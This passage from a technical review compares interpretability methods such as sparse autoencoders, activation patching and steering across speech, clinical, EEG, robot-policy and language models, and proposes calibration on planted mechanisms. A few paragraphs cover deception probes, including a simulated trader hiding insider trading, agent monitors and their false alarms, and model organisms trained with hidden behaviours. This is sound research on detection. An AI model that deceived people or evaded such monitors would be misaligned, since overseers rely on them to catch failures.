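The share exceeds 50% in only three of the 15 comparisons between seeds. Some of the difference between kinds of recording may come from the amount of data, because the speech sample had about ten times as many frames as the others, which gave rare features more chances to activate. For Whisper, the paper compares the finished SAE with an earlier stage of its training rather than with another seed, so its stability across seeds is unknown.

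Comparing HuBERT with Whisper avoids several of the usual matching problems because both models process the same recordings at 50 frames per second. At layer 12, only 3% of HuBERT's features have a counterpart in Whisper, compared with 51% across seeds. This is good evidence that the two dictionaries differ, but weaker evidence that the models represent different things, because the matching rule also rejects a broad feature that covers several narrow ones. For example, if a HuBERT feature is active on 100 frames and a Whisper feature is active on those and 150 others, their overlap is only 0.4.

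Aparin and colleagues also tested how many features they had to delete before a classifier could no longer recognise a spoken vowel. Deleting 19% of HuBERT's features almost erased the letter "A", while recognition of the other vowels held up until more than 27% were gone. The abstract combines these figures into a range of 19 to 27%, although only the first marks near-complete erasure.

They contrast this with text models, where deleting tens of features can remove a concept, and suggest that speech models store information more redundantly. However, the result depends heavily on the classifier. With a standard penalty on its weights, deleting 160 to 400 features was enough, compared with more than 1,000 without a penalty. The penalty may hide information that is still present, but without it the classifier was numerically unstable because there were more features than training examples.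 The number of features needed to erase a concept is therefore comparable between speech and text only if both use the same classifier and penalty, and a similar ratio of examples to features.

### One recipe on several clinical models

In *ECG-InterpBench*, Duan and Qiu (2026) compared six models of electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. They matched the SAEs on dictionary size, number of active features, relative depth and seeds. For each of 49 clinical measurements, such as heart rate, they chose the feature that correlated most strongly with it in the training data and tested that feature on new patients.

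The average correlations ranged from 0.27 to 0.35 across models. Learned features scored only 0.034 to 0.088 higher than random dictionaries of the same size, so random directions can produce most of the score. The best and worst models differ by about as much, so a ranking should use each model's score above its own random baseline. One model had the best reconstruction and another the highest correlations, and the same two models led on a second dataset.

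The dictionaries varied in effectiveness across models, even with matched settings. On the second dataset, the share of dead features ranged from 10% in one model to 55% in another.

In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) designed an SAE whose features each cover certain clinical variables and periods of time. They applied it to five models of hospital records and scored it by how much a prediction changed when they replaced the inputs it ranked as most important. Its performance depended on the model's architecture. It outperformed every other explanation method on four models, with scores of 0.043 to 0.097, but failed on the fifth, STraTS, where it scored only 0.016.

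One of the competing methods scored 0.071 on STraTS, higher than it did on any of the other four models, so STraTS does respond to its inputs. Yeo and colleagues attribute the SAE's low score to the way STraTS averages its activations, which mixes variables that their SAE needs kept separate. The score therefore reflects a limitation of the SAE method, and using it to compare STraTS with the other models would be invalid.

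### Labelling features without words

Waveforms and sensor readings contain no passages to read, so researchers have to find a feature's meaning in some other way.

Mishra generated **synthetic signals** with known trends, seasonal cycles and sudden jumps, and labelled each feature by the property its activation tracked most closely. Mishra left features below a minimum correlation unlabelled.

| Encoder block | Features that are active | Features with a label |
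|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.8% | 4.9% |
| 11 | 23.3% | 25.8% |
| 23 | 54.0% | 59.8% |

Mishra concludes that the last block is the richest in meaning. But the share of labelled features follows the share of active ones almost exactly, so the last block may simply have fewer dead features. (The labelled share can be higher if the two counts come from different data.)

**Labelled recordings** let researchers search directly for features that respond to a known sound. Aparin and colleagues found features for laughter, sneezing and whispering, but no reliable ones for breathing or animal sounds. They also aligned recordings with transcripts and labelled a feature with a phoneme (a unit of speech sound) if that phoneme occurred in most of the frames that activated the feature. At least one active feature had the right label in 92% of frames in Whisper and 89% in HuBERT. If each frame had 50 active features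 with labels chosen at random from 40 phonemes, 72% of frames would still meet this criterion, so the scores should be compared with a control that uses shuffled labels.

The same group used **automatic captions** to label features. They joined the moments that activated a feature into two-second clips, had a captioning model describe the clips, and used a language model to combine the descriptions. This produced labels such as "birds chirping", but a feature for the syllable "ba" was labelled "a man is speaking". The captioning model had been trained mainly on music and other sounds, so it lacked words for details of speech. A label can therefore be vague even when the feature is specific.

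Waveforms can serve as descriptions of features. *AudioSAE* averages the spectrograms around a feature's activations, which revealed HuBERT features for the beginning and end of speech. *CADENCE* (2026) uses a generative decoder to relate ECG features to waveforms, which can show the part of the heartbeat a feature involves.

Expert ratings test whether a label is plausible. Four clinicians gave 30 of Yeo and colleagues' labels average scores between 4.07 and 4.40 out of 5. But a language model wrote the labels, and it can describe almost any pattern fluently. The SAE-based explanations beat ordinary lists of important inputs in pairwise comparisons, but without the labels they had no clear advantage.

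**Removing part of the signal** tests whether a feature depends on that part. In *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation*, Cao, Li and Zhu (2026) removed the alpha band (8 to 12 Hz) from EEG recordings, which measure electrical activity from the scalp, and measured how much the SAE features changed. They compared this with removing an equally wide band at 30 to 34 Hz. Across 27 combinations of model, dataset and depth, removing the alpha band changed the features 7.33 times as much on average.

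But the alpha band is stronger, so removing it also distorts the recording more. Cao and colleagues therefore mixed each edited recording with the original until both edits caused the same distortion. The average ratio fell to 1.42, and it was above 1 in only 19 of the 27 combinations.

One of the three models was DINOv3, an image encoder with no training on brain signals, which received the EEG recordings as pictures. Before the correction, even its features responded more to the loss of alpha in every combination, so the uncorrected test would have found "alpha features" in it. After the correction, its average ratio was 1.02, compared with 1.41 and 1.81 for the two EEG models.

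How a researcher corrects for size can also reverse the conclusion. Dividing the original responses by the distortion gave a ratio of 1.32, while dividing them by the energy removed gave 0.28. Matching the edits beforehand removes the need to choose a divisor, but the researcher must still choose what to match.

A feature's label should also hold on unedited recordings. Cao and colleagues selected features that responded to alpha removal, but the features' average correlation with the amount of alpha was −0.07, so calling them alpha detectors would have been wrong. Their average absolute correlation was 0.143, compared with 0.101 for equally active control features.

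## Testing the methods on robot policies and other agents

A vision-language-action model (VLA) controls a robot by turning camera images and an instruction, such as "put the soup in the basket", into movements of the arm and gripper. Each movement changes the next image, so an intervention at one step alters every later input. Researchers usually score an intervention by whether the robot completes its task over a whole episode.

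Success rates can differ between models even when an intervention is equally accurate in both. Suppose that after an intervention, each choice a model makes has a 99% chance of being acceptable, and one bad choice ruins the episode. A model that chooses each of 300 movements separately succeeds in 0.99³⁰⁰, or 5%, of episodes. A model that plans 50 movements at a time and carries them all out makes only six choices, so it succeeds in 94% of episodes.

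### Activation injection

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, ran more than 420,000 episodes on five VLAs and on ACT, a robot policy that takes no instructions. They did most of the comparison between the VLAs in LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. Their main method, activation injection, extends activation patching to a whole episode. They record a policy's activations during task A, then run the policy on task B in a different scene and overwrite its activations with the recorded ones at every step.

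To find out which task the robot follows, they compare its action $a_t$ at step $t$ with the actions from ordinary runs of both tasks:

$$\Delta_t = \cos(a_t, a_t^A) - \cos(a_t, a_t^B).$$

Steps with $|\Delta_t| \le 0.05$ count as ties and are excluded. The override rate is the share of the remaining steps with $\Delta_t > 0.05$.

| Model | Success at task B | Override rate, ties left out | Share of ties | Override rate, ties included |
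|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 2.6% | 99.6% | 0.3% | 99.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 5.0% | 96.4% | 20.9% | 77.9% |
| X-VLA | 0.0% | 99.8% | 60.0% | 39.5% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 0.0% | 57.0% | 5.6% | 6.7% |
| SmolVLA | 0.0% | 52.1% | none | 52.1% |

X-VLA has a slightly higher override rate than π0.5 when ties are left out, but that rate covers only 40% of X-VLA's steps. With ties included, its rate is 39.5%, almost exactly what we would get by counting every tie as a failure to override (0.40 × 0.998 = 0.399). But a tie doesn't show which task the robot is following, because its movement resembles both recordings about equally, as when both tasks begin by lowering the arm. X-VLA could therefore be following task A in anywhere from 40% to nearly 100% of steps. For π0.5, the same reasoning gives a range of 99.3 to 99.6%. Choosing pairs of tasks that require clearly different movements would narrow the range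 for X-VLA.

Ties explain little of the drop for GR00T. Its last two figures use the velocity of the robot's hand instead of the full action, and they come from 180 episodes instead of 270. X-VLA's rate with ties included also depends on the metric, rising to 52.8% with hand velocity. Grant and colleagues therefore advise comparing models only on the same metric.

The rates also average over different experiments. SmolVLA has two parts, a vision-language model that processes the images and the instruction, and an action expert that generates the movements. The override rate was 78.6% when injecting into the expert and 25.6% when injecting into the vision-language model. The reported 52.1% is the average of the two, whereas the figure for π0.5 comes from its expert alone. GR00T's 57.0% is the average for three groups of tasks, with rates of 85.6%, 52.2% and 33.3%. The lowest is from long tasks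 that the π0.5 figure leaves out.

An override rate of 50% can also arise by chance. Injecting a random direction of the same length into π0.5 gave 45.5%, because an aimless movement resembles either recording about equally often. With no injection, the rate was close to zero. A stricter control uses the real recording with its steps in random order. In one test on π0.5, this still gave 87%, compared with 100% in the correct order, so most of the override doesn't depend on the order of the steps.

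ACT's 0% rate is not useful as a control because the experimenters intervened at a point that doesn't affect the output, so the injection left its actions unchanged.

### How much the injection determines

The injection replaces the output of the last two of the 18 layers in π0.5's action expert, at all 50 action positions. In any patching experiment, copying everything after the final layer must reproduce the other run's output. Here, only the random noise from which π0.5 builds each set of movements can still differ. Grant and colleagues confirmed that injecting the recorded activations together with the recorded noise reproduces the original action exactly. The 99.6% is therefore close to the result the method guarantees, so it is weak evidence about what the policy represents.

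In SmolVLA, they replaced only the MLP outputs because of how the code is structured, leaving the rest of the residual stream intact. They attribute SmolVLA's lower override rate to the way its two parts interleave, but a weaker injection would also lower the rate. Injecting only MLP outputs into π0.5 would help separate the two explanations.

They repeated the π0.5 experiment on a physical arm, this time with matched noise. The arm followed the recorded task in 26 of 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. In the remaining eight, it first reached for the recorded target, a soft toy, but failed to grasp it. The arm followed the recorded task in none of 49 trials without injection and in one of 48 when a random direction was injected. This rules out general disruption as the cause.

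Grant and colleagues then moved the recorded task's object by 10 to 15 cm. With injection, the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials, and they conclude that the policy stores movements bound to fixed coordinates. But a policy that tracked objects perfectly would also have reached for the old position, because the injected activations were recorded with the object there and determine almost the whole movement. Without injection, the policy they tested did reach the displaced object.

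Runs without injection give better evidence for the conclusion. When other researchers shifted objects in LIBERO, π0.5's success rate fell from 92–98% to 8–38%. To study the mechanism behind this drop, an experimenter could inject at earlier layers, so that later layers can still respond to the current scene.

### Good reconstructions that stop the robot

Grant and colleagues also trained SAEs on π0.5's action tokens, which number 50 in each pass. Averaging the tokens before encoding them cut the success rate from 89.9% to 3.3%, although the SAE explained over 95% of the variance. That 95% probably refers to variance in the averaged activations. If two tokens have activations of 1 and 3, an SAE can reproduce their average of 2 perfectly, but writing 2 back to both positions makes both wrong.

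| Model | Success without an SAE | SAE on each token | SAE on the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 89.9% | 81.3% | 3.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4% | 80.1% | 7.3% |
| X-VLA | 95.2% | 50.6% | 80.4% |
| SmolVLA | 67.3% | 67.2% | 66.4% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 83.9% | 80.0% | 82.6% |

Grant and colleagues conclude that the best way to pool tokens depends on the architecture, but part of the pattern comes from how they write the result back. When they added only the SAE's change to the original activations, success with averaging rose from 0 to 73% in OpenVLA-OFT, from 2 to 82% in GR00T and from 3 to 100% in X-VLA, each in a single setting. They did not run this check on π0.5.

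The original OpenVLA fails even with an SAE on each token. It expresses a movement as seven tokens, each chosen from 256 bins. Inserting SAEs that explained 87 to 96% of the variance reduced its success to zero at every layer except the last. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, found the same contrast with their own SAEs:

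| Place of insertion | Variance explained | Success without the SAE | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 0 | 91.1% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 16 | 99.9% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 31 (last) | 99.5% | 68.0% | 34.8% |
| π0.5 vision-language part, layer 11 | 96.3% | 96.8% | 97.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 17 (last) | 95.9% | 96.4% | 97.2% |

Both groups attribute the failure to small errors that lead to the wrong bin being chosen and then compound over tokens and steps. Jin and colleagues add that failed runs typically collapse to near-zero movements, after which the camera image stops changing and the robot stays stuck. Moving to a neighbouring bin would change a command by only 1/256 of its range, so the errors must either cause larger jumps or build up. Recording how far the chosen bins move would test this.

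Explained variance may also be misleading in OpenVLA. At layer 16, the SAE explained 99.9% of the variance, although only 3% of its features were active. That could happen if a single direction dominates the activations, as Delisle and Tan found in other models.

Whatever the cause, no single threshold for explained variance works for both models, since 95.9% is enough in π0.5 but 99.9% is not enough in OpenVLA. A comparison of robot policies should report the success rate with an unedited reconstruction alongside the normal success rate. It should also report the error in single actions on recorded inputs and the number of times the model runs per episode, because these help distinguish a poor reconstruction from small errors that accumulate.

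### Instructions that the policy encodes but may not follow

In every VLA that Grant and colleagues studied, a linear probe identified the kind of instruction with over 99% accuracy. Yet OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 96% of the time with an empty instruction on LIBERO's object tasks, where the scene usually reveals the goal. On the goal tasks, which all share one scene, removing the instruction cut its success from 98% to 12%. They conclude that most of the models rely on language only when the scene leaves the goal open. The effect varied greatly between models. On the object tasks, removing the instruction reduced success from 91% to 32% in π0.5 and from 89% to 0% in SmolVLA.

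They also tested whether an edit could replace the instruction. With meaningless filler words as the instruction, π0.5 completed the chosen task in 12 of 150 episodes. Adding one direction at an early layer of its vision-language part raised this to 113, while adding a random direction led to 6 successes. In SmolVLA, a single direction never worked, but a separate edit for each word position succeeded in 26 of 50 episodes. An experimenter who tried only the single direction would wrongly conclude that this part of SmolVLA doesn't carry the goal.

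Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, changed the instructions given to two VLAs and measured each layer's effect with activation patching and with attribution patching, a faster gradient-based approximation. The two methods agreed closely in GR00T N1.7 (r = 0.946) but not in π0.5 (r = 0.089). When directions were reversed, such as "left" for "right", attribution patching estimated effects near zero for several π0.5 layers where activation patching found a strong negative effect. An approximation validated on one robot policy therefore needs to be checked again on the next. Both measurements also used recorded demonstrations, so they cover single predictions, not whole episodes.

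A patch can change a robot's action substantially without moving it closer to the intended action. *STAGE* (2026) describes a preliminary test that patched one layer of OpenVLA on 100 examples, using activations from an instruction that named a different object. The patch changed the action by 1.135 on average, nearly as much as the new instruction itself did (1.290). But the patched action was 1.344 away from the action for the new object, slightly farther than the unpatched action was.

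### One name, opposite effects

In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) named SAE features after the movements they predict and kept only the names that still held on new episodes. They then fixed one feature at a high value while the robot ran. For 12 of 14 motion concepts in OpenVLA, the robot made the named movement in at least 92% of steps, up from at most 25%.

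In π0.5, the features pushed the arm the wrong way. Holding the feature for movement along +x at a fixed value lowered the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%, while doing the same with random features gave 48%. Ahmed and colleagues found that the gradient of the action pointed against every direction that predicted the same decision, including those from supervised probes. They attribute the reversal to the way π0.5 encodes its decisions. In terms of the factor model, the loading has a different sign in the two policies, although the features' activations justify giving them the same name. Experimenters should check the sign of an effect in each model before comparing its strength.

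The success rate can hide such differences. Jin and colleagues ranked features by their activations in three ways, then removed the top ones one at a time. In the action expert of π0.5, this reduced success from 96% to almost zero under nearly every ranking, but in the vision-language part it reduced success by at most 3 percentage points. Because nearly all the results were at the bottom or top of the scale, the success rate can't show which features matter more or what they do. Measuring the robot's movement was more informative. Amplifying either of two features by half made the robot lift a bowl 6 to 7 cm higher, and it still completed every trial. One of the two features had been sampled at random rather than picked by the rankings.

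### From the first movement to the end of the task

Some interventions perform about equally well on a single prediction but differ over a whole episode. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) compares ordinary SAE features with features that each span three dimensions, using both to try to make a robot pick up a different object from the one in its instruction. On the first predicted movements, SAE features reproduced 82% of the effect of full patching and the three-dimensional features 84%. The gap was wider on a real robot, although that test used different scenes. With the intervention running throughout, the robot completed 45 of 60 trials with SAE features and 56 of 60 with the three-dimensional features.

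The strength of steering may also need to change as the scene does. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that strong fixed steering reduced success on LIBERO to as little as 1.8%, while steering that adjusts to feedback kept it close to the normal 71%. Using a fixed strength could make a valid feature look harmful in whichever policy tolerates less disturbance.

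Feedback from the scene also makes later activations harder to interpret. In *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026), when steered robots succeeded, their activations resembled those of normal successful runs throughout the episode, while in failed runs they often drifted back to the failure pattern. The paper presents this as confirmation that these regions of activation space are linked to task execution. But a robot that is succeeding also receives images of a task going well, which would produce similar activations even if the steering had contributed nothing. Comparing activations on the same recorded images would remove this effect.

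The trial procedure can also favour an intervention. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) takes a steering direction from simulation and applies it to a real robot. Success rose from 37.2% to 74.4%, which would fit 16 and 32 successes in 43 trials. But the unsteered policy always ran first, and steering began only after an operator noticed a failure, so steering could raise the success rate but not lower it. Applying a random direction after failures in the same way would show how much of the gain comes from the steering direction.

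### Game-playing and language agents

Games avoid some of these problems. A researcher can restore a position exactly, and a search program can often establish which moves are best. Jenner and colleagues reported in 2024 that a probe on a chess network could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy in selected positions. Patching also showed that activations on the squares of future moves affected the network's choice. In 2025, Bush and colleagues probed for the planned moves of an agent that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Changing the agent's activations along the probes' directions made it carry out different plans.

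The Sokoban result is stronger evidence about an agent than the chess result, because it includes what the agent did next rather than only single positions. Both networks have specific activations for each square of the board, so the researchers knew where to probe and patch. Robot policies and language agents have no such fixed correspondence, so success with these methods on board games is little reason to expect success elsewhere.

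There is little evidence for language agents, which call tools and read the results over many steps. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained probes for deception on simple prompts and tested them on more realistic cases, including a simulated trader who hides insider trading. At a threshold that falsely flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probes detected 95 to 99% of the deceptive responses. This supports transfer to new kinds of prompts, but the result covers responses, not long trajectories.

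If a monitor has a 1% false-alarm rate per response and its errors are independent, a harmless trajectory of 100 steps has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. Real errors tend to cluster, so the true figure could be much lower, but nobody can calculate it from single prompts. To keep false alarms from accumulating over steps, Ahmed and colleagues set their robot monitor's threshold on whole successful episodes and require several high scores in a row for an alarm. In simulation, the monitor detected failures of π0.5 with an AUROC of 0.991 and raised false alarms in 3% of successful episodes.

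On a physical robot, the same kind of monitor reached an AUROC of only 0.70 on one task and 0.60 on another. The operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong, so the recordings contained little of the failure. Trajectory length can inflate a score, because failing agents often continue until the step limit. A test on language agents should therefore compare successful and failed trajectories over the same number of steps.

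## Deciding what the results license, and reporting them

A patching effect can recur across prompts, exceed its nulls and persist under a second way of corrupting the input, yet an effect of the same size can represent twice as much of the construct in an image model as in a text model. To detect this difference, a researcher needs models that contain a known amount of the construct.

### Calibrating on planted mechanisms

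Researchers can calibrate an interpretability method on models built to contain a mechanism of known strength $s$, much as thermometer makers mark a scale using melting ice and boiling water. For example, they could give a model two separate routes from the input to the answer and set $s$ as the share of the final logit difference that comes through the first route. That route contributes nothing at $s = 0$ and produces the whole answer at $s = 1$. The strength has to come from the construction, because if researchers estimated it by patching, the calibration would compare patching with itself.

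1. Build models at several strengths in each group, planting the same mechanism in the same way.
2. Score all of them with the instrument, using settings fixed in advance.
3. In each group, fit the line score $= a + bs$.
4. Compare the slopes $b$ to test metric invariance, then the intercepts $a$ to test scalar invariance.

Here $b$ is the factor model's loading and $a$ is its intercept. Because $s$ is known, one instrument is enough to estimate both, and the researcher doesn't have to decide which audio contrast corresponds to which text contrast. Calibration can also detect a bias that affects every item equally, which the tests for questionnaires cannot.

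The following example is invented. A researcher builds 20 text models and 20 image models, four at each of the strengths 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and finds

$$\text{text: score} = 0.02 + 0.90s, \qquad \text{image: score} = 0.15 + 0.45s.$$

A score of 0.60 then gives $s = 0.58/0.90 = 0.64$ in a text model and $s = 0.45/0.45 = 1.00$ in an image model.

The ratio of the slopes is 0.45/0.90 = 0.50. If their standard errors are 0.05 for text and 0.06 for images, the standard error of the ratio is about

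$$0.50\sqrt{\left(\frac{0.05}{0.90}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{0.06}{0.45}\right)^2} = 0.072,$$

which gives a 95% interval of about 0.36 to 0.64. Suppose the researcher chose a margin of 0.80 to 1.25 beforehand, the range that drug regulators commonly use when they compare a generic drug with the original. The whole interval lies outside it, so the slopes differ by more than the margin allows. The intercepts differ by 0.13, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.04 to 0.22 in this design.

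| Claim about natural models | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Both models have the mechanism, because both score 0.60 | Survives | Without the mechanism, 95% of text models would score below about 0.16 and 95% of image models below about 0.32 |
| In the image model, layer 12 has more of it than layer 20 | Survives, with a condition | The score rises with $s$ in image models |
| Fine-tuning had twice the effect in the text model (0.18 against 0.09) | Fails | Both changes correspond to a rise of 0.2 in $s$ |
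| Both models rely on it equally, because both score 0.60 | Fails | The strengths are 0.64 and 1.00 |

Even claiming that the mechanism is present requires a separate threshold for each group, since a score of 0.25 would be good evidence of it in a text model and no evidence in an image model. Ranking layers by score requires the researcher to also plant mechanisms of different strengths at different layers of one model. The score rises with the mechanism's strength across the 40 models, but a layer could still score highly for another reason.

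### Repairing the instrument or converting its scores

Unequal slopes sometimes have a cause that the researcher can fix. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) estimated how much each attention head and MLP adds to the residual stream along a refusal direction. The contributions should add up to the total, giving a ratio of 1. In OLMo-3-7B the ratio was 3.05, because this model rescales each module's output before adding it to the stream and the method left that step out. With the rescaling included, the ratio was 0.9999. Llama and Qwen models don't rescale at that point, so the uncorrected method works for them, and a comparison would have made OLMo's components look three times as strong. The error passed the original check, which only required a ratio of at least 0.90.

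The choice of layer can have a similar effect. Reblitz-Richardson also measured whether adding harmful content to a request moves a model's refusal more than removing it does. At layer 16, this asymmetry was 0.82 in Llama-3.1-8B and −0.20 in OLMo, a gap of 1.03 before rounding. But Llama's decision was already fixed by that layer. At layer 12, before the decision was fixed in either model, the values were −0.28 and −0.54, and the gap shrank to 0.26. That remaining gap has no published interval, so it doesn't support a claim about size either. These cases come from a single research programme on four models, but they show how large such errors can be.

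If there is no fault to repair, the researcher might convert each score into a strength with $s = (\text{score} - a)/b$. In the invented example, this would give the two models strengths of 0.64 and 1.00. But individual models scatter around the lines, and given the scatter implied by the standard errors, the difference of 0.36 has a 95% interval of about −0.12 to 0.83. The conversion therefore can't establish which model relies more on the mechanism.

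A conversion may also fail on models unlike those used to fit it. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) reports this failure for methods that score which genes regulate others. Recalibrating the scores against experiments on one type of cell left an average error of 0.320 to 0.424 in the predicted probabilities for another type. Recalibrating on the second type reduced the error to between 0.002 and 0.031. A line fitted on small planted models could be just as wrong for a large natural one, whether the calibration passed or failed.

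### What exists, and what is missing

**Tracr** (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) is a compiler that translates a short program into the weights of the kind of transformer used for text, without any training. Steps that act on one position become MLPs, and steps that move information between positions become attention heads. For example, one program computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". An MLP marks each "x", and an attention head in the next layer averages the marks. Each variable has its own part of the residual stream, perpendicular to the others, so the correct answer for a probe or a patch is known exactly. But the models are unrealistic because most of their weights are zero and they lack the normalisation step that caused the threefold error in OLMo.

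**InterpBench** (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) makes the models more realistic by training them. The researchers assign each step of a known program to a component of a new transformer. During training, they swap that component's activation between two inputs and penalise the network unless its output changes as the program's would. They also swap the activations of unassigned components and penalise any change in the output. Without this second penalty, components outside the intended circuit still affected the answer. The collection has 86 small transformers, each with a single circuit.

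The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares methods on four tasks and five language models, only one of which has a planted circuit. In that model, patching every connection individually identified the circuit's connections less accurately than random scores did, with an AUROC of 0.28 compared with 0.44. The best method reached 0.81. On GPT-2, where nobody knows the true circuit, patching every connection individually scored best on faithfulness. Mueller and colleagues point out that they ran this method on fewer examples because it is slow, and that it tests connections one at a time. With only one planted model, it is hard to tell whether the low score is due to the method or to that model. Gupta and colleagues noticed that the models they trained have unusually small gradients, which may put some gradient-based methods at a disadvantage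 they wouldn't have on other models.

All three resources record whether a component belongs to the circuit, so we can use them to test whether an instrument finds the right components, but not how much its score rises with strength. Calibrating slopes requires a set of models with graded strengths, which none of the three provides.

The training technique behind InterpBench isn't limited to text. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the original version and used it on one task with images of handwritten digits and two language tasks. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) applies it to glucose forecasts for people with type 1 diabetes. But there seems to be no collection like InterpBench for images, audio or robot actions. A robot-action model in such a collection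 would also need a planted mechanism whose strength stays the same as the scene changes.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) notes that vision models often lack clearly defined tasks, and that two pictures of the same class may take different paths through the network. Researchers therefore judge image circuits by how well they perform. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) reports a method whose circuits are as accurate as those from the best approach adapted from language models, but have about a tenth of the connections. However, only a planted circuit could confirm that the smaller circuit is the one the model uses.

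### The planting method affects the score

Model organisms are models that researchers train to show a particular unusual behaviour, so that others can test whether their methods detect it. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained 61 of them in seven ways. The models in one group, for example, bring up submarines whenever the conversation turns to military matters. Within each group, they adjusted the training until the models showed the behaviour about equally often.

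The interpretability scores still varied widely. One method uses an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It identified the behaviour 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models, but only 16.3% in 96 further models that had learned the behaviour from the first set's responses. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, so repeating one training recipe with new seeds would not have revealed this variation.

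Equal behaviour doesn't guarantee equal mechanisms, so the lower scores may be partly correct. Szablewski and colleagues also didn't vary the strength of the behaviour within a group, so they couldn't estimate a slope. But the result raises a serious concern that calibration may depend on the planting method. If a second planting method gave the invented text models a slope of 0.60 instead of 0.90, the slope ratio would be 0.75 instead of 0.50. A calibration should therefore use at least two planting methods in each group and include the variation between methods in its interval.

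### When nothing can be planted

Nobody knows how to plant most natural mechanisms, such as the one a model uses to recognise sarcasm, at a chosen strength, so researchers studying them have to rely on weaker evidence.

**Agreement between methods** can support claims that a construct is present and claims about rankings within a model. If patching and a removal test pick out the same layers, an error specific to patching is less likely. But agreement can't replace comparing slopes. If both methods have half the slope in image models that they have in text models, both will wrongly indicate that an image model has half as much of the construct as a text model with the same amount.

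**Predictions about behaviour** test whether the instrument measures the intended construct. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recommend predictions on which rival explanations disagree, including predictions about what should stay the same. In their zebra finch example, suddenly silencing one brain region stops the birds' song because it also disrupts circuits further along, but birds that permanently lose the region recover their song. For a layer thought to carry colour, a useful prediction is that, in both models, removing it damages answers about colour but not about number.

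These tests also need controls. Steering Llama-3.1-8B along a "harmfulness" direction seemed to switch 23% of its replies between refusing and complying. When Reblitz-Richardson later repeated the test and included random directions of the same length, the harmfulness direction switched no replies, while the random ones switched many borderline replies. Behaviour can't provide the missing scale either, because the model organisms had matched behaviour but very different scores.

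**Known totals** are the best substitute for a planted model where they exist. The threefold error in OLMo was found because the contributions had to add up to a quantity that the researcher could measure directly. This check can't be used for a probe's accuracy, which has no such total.

### Existing proposals for reporting

*Position*, from May 2026, asks researchers to disclose the assumptions behind causal claims. It audited ten papers and found that none ran a test that could refute its own assumptions, though three included a partial sensitivity analysis. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as causal support without stating the assumptions that would justify this, and three did so in part. The other two, both critiques of existing methods, distinguished such scores from causal support.

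One person coded the ten papers, which had been chosen deliberately, so the counts describe those papers and not the field. The larger audit of 30 papers is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because its coders read only titles, abstracts and publication details and so could not tell whether the body of a paper had a section on assumptions.

In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) start from two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same behaviour. A third paper found both partly right but not comparable, because their methods differed. Lan and colleagues want a public platform for replications, negative results and criticism, which the field would use to develop guidelines. Their draft examples include repeating a patching study with other metrics and corruptions, and checking that a method recovers the known mechanism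 in a Tracr model before using it on a model whose mechanism is unknown. They also suggest describing every circuit by its components, connections, interventions and numerical outcomes, so that claims can be compared between laboratories.

Reporting results in the same format doesn't put them on the same scale. Two laboratories could use this format for the invented text and image models and report 0.60 for both, even though the actual strengths are 0.64 and 1.00. *Position* lists assumptions for patching, but they concern one model at a time, and a Tracr check covers only small text-type transformers. Hu and colleagues ask which parts of a mechanism stay the same across models, but they give no rule for comparing scores. *Mechanistic Validity* requires a test of invariance, but an imprecise measurement can pass it.

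### A standard for claims about two models

The table applies only if each model has already passed its own checks on repeats and nulls. Each row also requires the evidence in the rows above it, but the third and fourth rows don't require the ranking of layers.

| Claim | Level needed | Required evidence | Pass rule | Permitted wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models have it | Configural | Scores and nulls in each group; a removal test; a second method | Each score exceeds the 95th percentile of its own group's null, and removal has the predicted effect | "Both models have X, as measured by this instrument" |
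| One layer has more of it than another | A score that rises with X in that model | Layers of known strength, or agreement between methods with different errors | The 95% interval for the difference excludes zero | "Within this model, layer 12 has more X than layer 20" |
| A change had the same effect in both | Metric | Planted models at several strengths, made in at least two ways | The 90% interval for the slope ratio lies within the margin, and so does the one for the difference between the two changes | "X changed by a similar amount in both models" |
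| Model A has more of it than model B | Scalar | The same, with planted models at zero strength | Slopes and intercepts both pass, and the gap exceeds any bias that the margins allow | "Model A has more X than model B" |
| Text models in general have more of it | Scalar, across models | Several independent model families in each group | The interval still excludes zero when families, not prompts, are the unit | "In the families tested, text models have more X" |

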